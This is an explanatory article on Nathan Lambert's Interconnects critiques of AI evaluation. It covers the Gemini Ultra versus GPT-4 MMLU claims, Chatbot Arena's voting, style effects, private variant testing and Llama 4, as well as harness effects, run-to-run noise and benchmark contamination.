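# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects on AI evaluation: benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench

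## Who is Nathan Lambert, and why does he call AI companies' test scores marketing?

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and writes Interconnects, a newsletter about how they work and who builds them. After a doctorate at Berkeley, he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable AI models, in May 2022. His team there ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which automatically tested and ranked those models. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* (2026) that he made RewardBench there, a test for one component of AI training, and worked on the Tülu and Olmo models. He left in June 2026 and now runs Trillium Labs, a new non-profit for open AI research. The slides for his November talk at Cornell, *Pushing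 Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), list him as executive director.

Lambert therefore has a stake in much of what he criticises. He builds benchmarks himself, and the models he has trained compete with the ones whose scores he distrusts. According to a disclosure on Interconnects, he has also been a paid adviser since June 2026 to Mercor, which hires professionals to write training and test material for AI companies, and to Arcee AI, which builds open models. His work also helps him notice details, such as an unpublished prompt or the cost of grading, that someone who only reads press releases would miss.

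### Benchmarks, votes and private tests

People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In 2023, companies most often quoted MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to biology.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves the model towards answers that people prefer. Since people cannot read every answer, developers train a reward model to score each answer as a stand-in for human preference or correctness. A related shortcut, LLM-as-a-judge, uses one language model to grade another's answers.

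Lambert distinguishes several ways of judging the finished assistant. Academic benchmarks such as MMLU have an answer key. On public voting sites, chiefly Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers. Companies with a product can also run private A/B tests, in which they give different customers different models and compare how well each group fares.

In May 2023, in Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, he considered these options for a company that wants to put a language model into a product. He concluded that neither the classic benchmarks nor the chatbot rankings would show the company which model to choose. He was criticising his own team's work as much as anyone's. Every test on the Open LLM Leaderboard was then multiple choice, which is weak evidence of how well a model drafts an email or repairs a program. Chatbot Arena did cover conversation,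 but its voters were probably mostly technical people asking about code and trivia, and Lambert suspected that many votes only separated a decent answer from a bad one. He expected a typical company to need a model for at most two or three kinds of task, and neither ranking showed which models were good at which tasks.

The graders were biased too. Developers of open models often announced that their model beat ChatGPT in some percentage of comparisons, usually with GPT-4 as the judge. Lambert's team gave the same data to people and to GPT-4, and found that people tended to prefer the second answer while GPT-4 tended to prefer the first. In the short term, he advised companies to write a few hundred new prompts for their own task, keep them out of training, and have people rate the answers in random order. He thought companies would eventually have to treat A/B tests on their own customers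 as the ground truth.

Another complaint in that post was that Meta had not released the prompts it used to test its LLaMA models. Outsiders who ran the same benchmarks got substantially different scores.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

On 6 December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced a new family of Google models. Google's launch page listed a score of 90.0% on MMLU for the largest, Gemini Ultra, compared with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Six days later, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, reported in *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) that GPT-4 had scored 90.10%, slightly above Ultra's 90.04% before rounding. Lambert published *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* the next day. He wrote that "the numbers are marketing, not science" when there is no semblance of a fair comparison.

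A gap of 0.06 points on a test of that size is about eight questions. Lambert didn't estimate the noise at the time, but he gave an estimate in a 2026 course lecture, *Lecture 12*. When his group ran the same models on MMLU several times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Those were different models in a different set-up, but a lead of about a quarter of that standard deviation is no evidence that GPT-4 was the better model.

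It is more interesting how both numbers got above 90 in the first place, because under the usual method GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra only 83.7%. The usual method is "5-shot": the prompt contains five solved examples before the real question. Google's headline figure came from something more elaborate, which the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, labels CoT@32. CoT stands for chain of thought, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The procedure runs like this:

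1. The model answers the question 32 times, with written reasoning each time.
2. If the share of answers that agree is above a threshold, that answer counts. Google chose the threshold on a separate set of validation questions.
3. If agreement falls short, the procedure throws the 32 answers away and takes the model's single most likely answer without reasoning (the "greedy" answer).

Microsoft used Medprompt, which its researchers had developed for medical exam questions. Medprompt calls the model several times per question and combines the results. The final version, Medprompt+, added a simpler prompt and used GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer to help choose one. Microsoft said the whole work took a couple of days.

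| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Source of the GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | OpenAI's published figure |
| Greedy answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | Google |
| 32 reasoned answers, plain majority | 85.0% | 87.3% | Google |
| 32 reasoned answers with threshold (CoT@32) | 90.04% | 87.29% | Google |
| Medprompt, 5 calls | no test | 89.1% | Microsoft |
| Medprompt, 20 calls | no test | 89.56% | Microsoft |
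| Medprompt+ | no test | 90.10% | Microsoft |

Ultra scores higher than GPT-4 under one of the four methods tried on both models. The threshold rule raised Ultra's score five points above a plain majority vote but didn't improve GPT-4's. That is a real finding about Ultra, and it may be useful to someone willing to pay for 32 answers to every question, but it is a poor basis for telling the public which model knows more.

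Lambert's main objection, though, was that neither company could test the other's model. He was right that Microsoft couldn't try Medprompt+ on Ultra, which was not yet public. But he was wrong about Google, whose team ran GPT-4 with the CoT@32 procedure in November 2023 through OpenAI's paid API, the interface that lets outside programs send questions to a model. The technical report lists the result next to Ultra's. Google left it out of the launch graphic, which compared Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 5-shot 86.4% and acknowledged in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

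Google arguably did something worse than what Lambert accused it of. It had a like-for-like number, but in the picture most people would see, it used a different one that increased its lead from 2.75 points to 3.6.

Lambert also got the method wrong. He described the mismatch as 32-shot against 5-shot, as if Google had put 32 solved examples in the prompt, but the 32 refers to sampled answers. The mistake is easy to make, and DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Multimodal Challenger* also has "32 examples". He then dismissed the mismatch as less important than the lack of access, but the table suggests the opposite, since the choice of method decides who wins. Lambert admitted in the post that he had not read the Medprompt paper, and he seems to have only skimmed Google's report.

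Lambert passed over a comparison that would have supported his argument better. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google measured GPT-4 at 52.9% through the API. A few weeks later, Microsoft reported 68.42% for GPT-4, about 15 points higher, with no solved examples in the prompt. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan looked into figures like these for *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024). He read Microsoft's code, found no clever prompting, and concluded that the team had used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model in the same family. Google's table gives the month of its test but not the model version, so the two companies probably tested different models and called both "GPT-4".

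### Could an outsider check the scores?

Ultra was still unavailable that month, but Google had opened the smaller Gemini Pro to paying developers. Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), a group mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested Pro and three other models between 11 and 22 December for *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, using the same prompts and scoring for all four. Google had reported 71.8% for Pro on 5-shot MMLU, a little ahead of the 70% it listed for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Akter and colleagues got lower scores for both, with Pro at 65.22%, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 67.75%.

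With chain of thought the gap was even larger, 62.09% against Google's 79.13%, but this was not a fair test of Google's figure because Google had sampled eight answers per question. The Carnegie Mellon group sampled only one because more would have cost too much. They attributed the lower scores to sensitivity to prompts. They also found that Pro picked option D far too often, and on the 5-shot test they marked any reply that did not begin with the answer letter as wrong, which could hurt one model more than another. An independent team with paid access, which had even been in touch with the Gemini team about prompts, could not reproduce a ranking that Google had published two weeks earlier, though this does not show that Google inflated anything.

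The rerun bears on a reader's objection to Lambert's post. Lambert had described the problem as one of closed models, and said that nobody could verify Google's claims without more access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The reader asked whether the real split was between open and closed evaluation code. For checking a score, the reader was mostly right. Akter and colleagues needed only an API and a published test script, not the weights, but they were hindered because Google had released neither its exact evaluation details nor the model's answers. Microsoft's case only partly fits, because the company published scripts for its results, but Medprompt+ relied on confidence scores that OpenAI's public API did not yet return. In December 2023, an outsider could therefore read the method but not run it.

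Lambert's demand for more openness is more convincing here, because open test code doesn't show why a model scores well. He mentioned rumours that companies raise their scores by mixing instruction data (example requests with good answers) into the end of pretraining, the stage before post-training in which a model learns to predict text. Google's own report shows how much a small change in training data can do. After a hundred extra training steps on web pages matching the training set of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, Ultra scored 96.0% on that test. Without them, and with a somewhat different prompt, it scored 87.8%. Google disclosed this and published the lower figure. Another company could do the same training without disclosing it, and rerunning the test through an API would not reveal it.

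Lambert exempted OpenAI and Anthropic from his charge. He wrote that the episode made him trust them more, because people who just want to build the best possible model still held power there. Both companies later published comparisons that favored their own models. Chan found that when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale and outscored Opus on more than half of their shared benchmarks. OpenAI then advertised GPT-4o's MMLU score of 88.7%, measured with chain of thought, beside the scores of rivals tested without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. In January 2024, Lambert had already predicted in *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's* that the charge would soon apply to developers of open models too.

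Chan is more careful than Lambert about motive, because rivals update their models without notice and an unfair comparison can be an honest mistake. Chan also still takes a large gap between two scores as evidence of a better model. Chan's view seems right here too. "Marketing" fairly describes Google's launch graphic and Microsoft's 0.06 points, but not the technical report, which provides nearly all the evidence against the graphic.

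### Trust, performance and price

In March 2024, in Interconnects' *Evaluations*, Lambert considered who should evaluate AI models if companies cannot judge their own. He argued that tests used to be only about performance but had become about trust as well, while also getting more expensive. Trust here means that an evaluator has no reason to "cook the books". He uses performance more loosely, to cover both an organisation's technical skill and how much its test reveals about a model.

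Trust and technical skill tend not to go together. The US standards agency NIST is widely trusted but, in Lambert's view, has little to offer technically. Academics are in a similar position, with somewhat more skill. Start-ups were building promising tools, such as automatic attacks that probe a model for weaknesses, but any company loses trust when it tries to make money from AI.

Many of those who remain cannot afford to run evaluations. Developers once ran their tests on the chips that had just trained the model, at almost no extra cost. By 2024, a serious evaluation could mean paying human raters or paying OpenAI to use GPT-4 as a judge. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that used GPT-4 this way, cost between $5 and $15 per run. Google could easily pay that, but many university groups relied on donated computing time and had no credits for grading. Even Ai2 could not afford human testing for every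 model. The popular public rankings existed because somebody else paid for the computing. Hugging Face did so for the Open LLM Leaderboard because it brought traffic to the site, and Chatbot Arena did so in return for votes. Lambert thought governments might help, because they are willing to spend money purely for the sake of trust and secret test sets need someone to maintain them. In the 2026 lecture, he says a thorough run of modern agentic tests, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, costs more than $100,000.

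Ai2, then Lambert's employer, comes out best in this scheme. He thought it could offer both trust and technical skill, and pay for at least some of the expensive tests. He was open about his interest, and he announced RewardBench in the same post. But Ai2 is less neutral than he made it sound. Although it is a non-profit, it releases its own models and wants researchers to build on them, so it also benefits from flattering scores. When he left in 2026, Lambert wrote that work nobody has heard of is often worth close to nothing.

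## What does Chatbot Arena measure, and how can its ranking mislead?

On Chatbot Arena, companies neither set the questions nor mark the answers. LMSYS, a research group that began at Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023, and anyone can use it for free. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*:

1. A visitor types a prompt, on any subject.
2. The site sends it to two models and shows both answers without naming the models.
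3. The visitor votes for the better answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can keep chatting first.
4. The site reveals the names, and the vote counts towards both models' ratings.

The ratings use the scale that chess players know as the Elo score, on which only the gap between two players matters. If one model stands d points above another, the chance that a voter prefers it is

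P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 5-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.972), or about 50.7%. A 100-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or about 64%, so a model 100 points behind still wins more than a third of the time.

The site first used the Elo method from chess, which adjusts two ratings after each game. It later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve but finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. Two models can be compared without being matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. People still call the result an Elo score.

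Small leads take many votes to establish. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, two models 5 points apart would have to be compared about 18,500 times before the result could be distinguished from chance at the usual 95% level. In the Arena's January 2024 table of twelve well-known models, the most frequent pairing, GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 2.1, had 3,053 comparisons, which the site calls battles. Votes against other opponents also narrow the error, but a gap of a few points at the top of the list usually means very little.

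### Lambert's assessment in 2024

By May 2024 the leaderboard had 92 models and more than 910,000 votes, about 100,000 of them public. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, called it one of the most successful projects in his field since ChatGPT, but argued that very few organisations needed what it measured.

Lambert thought Chatbot Arena was very valuable to the big chatbot companies. OpenAI can run A/B tests on its own models, but it can't put Anthropic's model in front of its customers. The Arena compares rivals directly, which gives a company early warning of where its users might switch. The test is also public, and because visitors keep bringing new prompts, developers can't simply have their models memorise a fixed set of answers. Lambert's example of a company that should want to do well there was Meta, which makes its money by keeping people on its apps. He called the Arena a luxury,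 and mostly a matter of publicity, for firms that sell to other businesses or use a model as one part of a product. These firms learn their rank a few times a year and get little idea of what to fix.

Lambert worried most about how little anyone knew about the voters. When companies buy human preferences for training, they control who gives them and how. OpenAI's instructions for one such project ran to 16 pages, and his rule of thumb was that a team new to this work would throw out about a third of the data. Arena voters only have to say which answer is better. The Arena had also gathered fewer comparisons in total than Meta bought for Llama 2.

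The prompts also varied widely. About 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. Many visitors asked "What are you" to work out which model they had. One person asked whether it was right to aim for a certain share of women in management, then whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Lambert also noted that voters were generally thought to dislike refusals, which penalises a model even when it is right to decline. He preferred a ranking that used only English prompts and excluded short queries and ties, perhaps with a second version that excluded refusals.

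Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. That is reassuring about the voting, but it doesn't help a company whose customers ask different questions from Arena users.

Lambert was also concerned about the Arena's relationship with the companies it ranks. Days before his post, an anonymous model called "gpt2-chatbot" had appeared on the site, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had started tweeting about it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* that an error message had revealed that OpenAI made the model. Lambert disliked a big laboratory using well-meaning academics for marketing, and feared for one of the few transparent institutions left in AI. But he also wrote that LMSYS had told him the episode brought in 5 to 10 times the usual number of votes, and votes were what the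 site lacked most. The rest of his argument is available only to paying subscribers.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken any rule. The policy LMSYS (2024) published that March kept unreleased models off the public leaderboard but allowed companies to test them on the site.

### How much of the score is style?

Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, quickly rose to the top of the English leaderboard. After more than 50,000 battles, voters rated its 70-billion-parameter version level with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) analyzed the data to explain why. Some people accused Meta of "style doping", or giving the model a personality that wins votes. Lambert found the complaint funny. He argued that Meta's business is giving people what they like, and that among models of roughly GPT-4's quality, style affects the result more than the remaining differences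 between the models do.

In July, according to EEWorld, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini tied for first place with the full-size GPT-4o, a result that didn't match users' experience of the two models. Lambert devoted a post to this on 31 July, *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. LMSYS released 1,000 of the model's battles and looked at how refusals, length and formatting had affected the votes.

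A month later, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a statistical remedy in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation: length, and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The calculation estimates the effect of each feature on the votes and separates it from the model's rating. For length, it divides the difference between the two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

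After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B came third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Scale AI later reported in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* that users of its rival leaderboard also strongly preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers.

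Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method's weakness is its reliance on observed votes rather than experiments. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer and also more likely to be right, so a correction for length may take away credit that the model earned. The method seems just as likely to leave in credit that the model didn't earn, because none of the four features captures flattery, jokes or emoji. In September 2024, in *Artifacts Log 4*, Lambert still called the ranking the place to go, "despite its flaws", to see how models would do on easier real-world tasks.

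### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* puts that in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the Arena version's chatty, emoji-filled style.

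The Arena's team responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the battles and adding the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the team wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and promised to tighten the rules. According to press reports that month, the downloadable version ranked 32nd. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that Meta had not tuned this version for the Arena, "so it's further down" (quoted by Willison).

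In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called the results "fake" and the decision to withhold the model that was tested a major slight to Meta's community. "Fake" is too strong, because voters did give a model that score, and Meta's announcement contained the word "experimental". But Meta used the score to promote a different model. Google had done something similar with its Gemini launch graphic, which used a genuine number in a misleading comparison.

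A year earlier he had laughed at the complaints about Llama 3. The two reactions are compatible because anyone could download the Llama 3 that voters liked, so its score gave them some information about the model they would get. But he had also become more critical of the style itself. He now called the Arena version's character "juvenile", and wrote that many open models had pursued Arena scores at the expense of maths and code. He thought the released Maverick was quite smart and had a reasonable tone, and that the chatty version was ruining its technical reputation.

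### Does private testing inflate the scores?

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the Arena much more broadly. It combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of its authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Another, Noah A. Smith of Ai2, built RewardBench with Lambert. The Arena's team, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

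Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and could then publish only the best. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so a few attributions may be wrong.

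LMArena replied that every provider could do this and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI, though some of Cohere's tests were part of the investigation. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the old one didn't.

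Testing many versions can raise a score even if none is better than the others. Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants. Each score contains random error because it depends on a limited number of votes, and the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. At the time, the Arena announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, that gives a standard error of about 8 points, so the highest of ten scores is on average about 12 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 16.

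Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much bigger effects. Their paper gives roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena correctly objected that these numbers depend on how widely the variants' scores are assumed to spread. The first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is close to what random error alone would give. It added that the error shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. That's true, but companies advertise their scores on launch day, when few of those votes exist. An 11-point bonus is trivial as a measure of quality but can change which model ranks first.

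The Cohere team also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

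If the versions really differ, some of the gain is genuine. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That defence is fair as long as the company releases the version it tested and its competitors know they can test several versions too.

### Who gets the votes, and what can they do with them?

The Arena doesn't show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka ever passed 3.3%. They estimated that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That makes sense for a free chatbot site, but Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ranking.

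The two sides also disagreed about the share going to open models. LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of counting only 8.8%. Much of the disagreement is about what "open" means. Singh and colleagues list 8.9% for models with fully open-source licences and another 29.7% for "open-weight" models such as Llama, which people can download under more restrictive terms. The two figures add up to 38.6%.

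The data matters because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to it, and some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, the authors trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

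| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena correctly objected that the experiment can't show a 112% gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a machine judge rather than human votes. However, ArenaHard's rankings track the Arena's very closely. The table doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the gains are "highly specific", since a model could become much better at answering people's questions without improving on MMLU. The experiment does show that Arena data helps a lot with Arena-like prompts, and some companies get far more of that data than others.

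Retired models can also distort the ranking. The paper found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a rating earned on the old mix of prompts, and because Bradley–Terry calculates all the ratings together, its old results also affect the ratings of the remaining models. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

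### The Arena in 2026

The Arena has kept some of those promises. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025. Arena's rules, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), state that providers may test several variants. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, its score is now labeled preliminary until it receives enough new votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. That deals with much of the launch-day problem if people notice the label.

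Singh and colleagues' most urgent demand was that the Arena publish every score, including those of versions a company decides not to release. The Arena hasn't done this. It still sends the results of unreleased models privately to the provider and then removes the models. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so in principle up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

The visitors have changed somewhat. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, about 37% of new prompts counted as hard and 26% involved coding, both substantially more than before. Lambert's pineapple example is probably less typical now, though people who choose to spend time comparing chatbots are still an unusual group.

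The biggest change is in ownership, because the research project is now a company. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. By June its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard. In 2024 Lambert worried that OpenAI was taking advantage of academics who ran the site as a service to the community. The Arena is now accountable to investors and has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

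## Why do benchmark scores say less about which model is better?

Lambert thinks scores on benchmarks with answer keys have become weak evidence for choosing between the leading models, even though they don't depend on what a crowd of visitors likes. He gives four reasons: companies don't publish their settings, scores change from run to run, test questions leak into training data, and the best models soon get nearly everything right.

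### Settings that nobody publishes

In *Building on evaluation quicksand*, an Interconnects post from October 2024, Lambert returned to his complaint about Gemini and GPT-4. He wrote that his earlier post had missed the deeper cause, which is that companies build tests mainly to guide their own training. A team choosing between two training runs wants a clear signal on the skill it is working on, so it adjusts the prompts, answer format and questions until it gets one. The company later publishes the score without the set-up that produced it. Lambert saw good intentions beneath the marketing, but thought scores from different companies were comparable only "with large error bars".

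The format of a model's answers can decide its score. A program often marks the test by looking for the answer in a particular place, such as after the words "The answer is". If the model has learned to put the answer somewhere else, the program may mark a correct answer as wrong. In his 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says such a mismatch can cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. He also found that he had to rerun the tests on his own set-up for every new open model, including Llama, because the default settings of public testing tools often don't suit a model and make it look worse than it is.

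He also complained that no company reveals which benchmarks it held out as a true test and which it used to guide training. He repeated the claim in the lecture, but by then it was no longer true of Ai2's Olmo team. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes tasks that the team kept out of its development decisions, and urges other developers to declare theirs. Most of the gains on the development tests carried over to the held-out ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) also includes benchmarks that the team didn't run until the model was finished.

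Even two copies of the same model can score differently. Lambert cites three bugs in vLLM, a program for running models, that held Kimi K2's success rate at calling tools below 20%. Fixing them raised it to 99.9%. For Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), an independent testing company compared 103 hosted versions of open models with its own copies in November 2026 and found that 24 scored significantly lower. Hosting companies compress models or alter the software to save money, and sometimes they introduce bugs.

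### The software around the model

The harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory, and it matters most in long tasks. Lambert gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. According to the lecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one.

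The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), confirms both numbers, which come from a variant of a game called TR87. It also reports, though Lambert doesn't mention it, that the same model scored 0.0% in another game, BP35, with or without the harness. The organisers concluded that a harness built for these games measures its designer's ingenuity more than the model's intelligence, and they kept such harnesses off the official leaderboard, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. Lambert's example is accurate, but the effect of a special tool for one game is weak evidence about ordinary benchmark scores.

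Better evidence came later in 2026 from harnesses that nobody had designed for the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the history grew long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old history instead, as ChatGPT does. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted settings like these as fair if they are available to every customer and the tester reports them along with the cost.

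The effect was even larger for OpenAI's next major model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on a private set of games at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning greatly affects scores on the standard harness but hardly affects them when models use their makers' memory features. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard harness is fair in one sense, because it gives every model the same conditions, but customers will use a model with its maker's memory features and should care more about the second score.

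### How large a lead is real?

A model's output is usually partly random, so its score changes when the same test is run again. Lambert's group measured this variation while building Olmo 3. They ran 14 models three times on each benchmark, calculated the standard deviation of each model's scores, and averaged the results, as he explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The average was 0.22 points for MMLU but 1.48 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA scores vary more partly because it has far fewer questions than MMLU. GPQA Diamond, a widely used version, has only 198, so each question is worth about half a point, as *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) points out.

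Suppose two companies each run GPQA once. Both scores contain noise, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is

√(1.48² + 1.48²) ≈ 2.1 points

If the errors follow a normal curve, two equally good models will differ by a point or more on GPQA about 63% of the time. A lead on GPQA must reach about 4.1 points to be distinguished from chance at the usual 95% level, compared with 0.6 points on MMLU. Each company would have to run GPQA about 17 times to establish a one-point lead. Lambert's rule of thumb in the lecture, that a gap of about one point between two press releases is noise, is therefore too lenient for GPQA and too strict for MMLU, at least when both companies use the same settings.

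Rerunning a test doesn't remove another source of uncertainty, which is that 198 questions are a small sample of graduate science. A model that gets 80% right could easily score five points higher or lower on a fresh set of similar questions. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but not all of it.

Repeating a test does reduce the effect of randomness in the answers. Running LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ten times per model moved it from Lambert's noisiest group to his most stable one. Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 repeats on a test of reading long documents and narrowed its margin of error from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. Many repeats are harder to run when each attempt takes hours. *AutoLab* (2026) gave 11 models three attempts at each of its long research and engineering tasks. For four of the models, the standard deviation between attempts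 was at least 40% of the average score. Reporting only the best of three attempts also raises the scores of erratic models more than those of steady ones.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination lets a model score well by remembering answers instead of working them out. It often happens by accident. Interconnects gives the example of PRM800K, a set of maths solutions from OpenAI that includes some of the test questions from the MATH benchmark. OpenAI wasn't using those questions as a test, but other developers unknowingly cheated by training on the data and then reporting their MATH scores.

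In the same year, Lambert found a stranger way for test questions to get into training data. The MagPie method uses an existing chatbot to write questions for training data. Some of these questions matched prompts in his RewardBench for up to 13 words in a row. Nobody had copied the test into that dataset, so the chatbot had probably been trained on the prompts and reproduced them.

Some companies may also train on benchmark questions on purpose. Lambert argued in January 2024 that a company with good private tests has a reason to train on the public ones, since they are high-quality material and it no longer needs them to measure progress. In the lecture he makes a milder version of the argument about MATH and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), which both come with official training questions. Using those isn't strictly contamination, because the test questions are different, but a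 model drilled on one kind of problem will look better at maths in general than it is.

The usual check is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. When Lambert and his colleagues did this for Ai2's Tülu 3, they found contamination in three popular open datasets. UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), Evol-CodeAlpaca with HumanEval (a programming test), and NuminaMath with MATH. Such a search can miss reworded questions, and it requires the training data, which the leading companies keep secret. An outsider can instead change the numbers in the problems and see whether the model's score drops.

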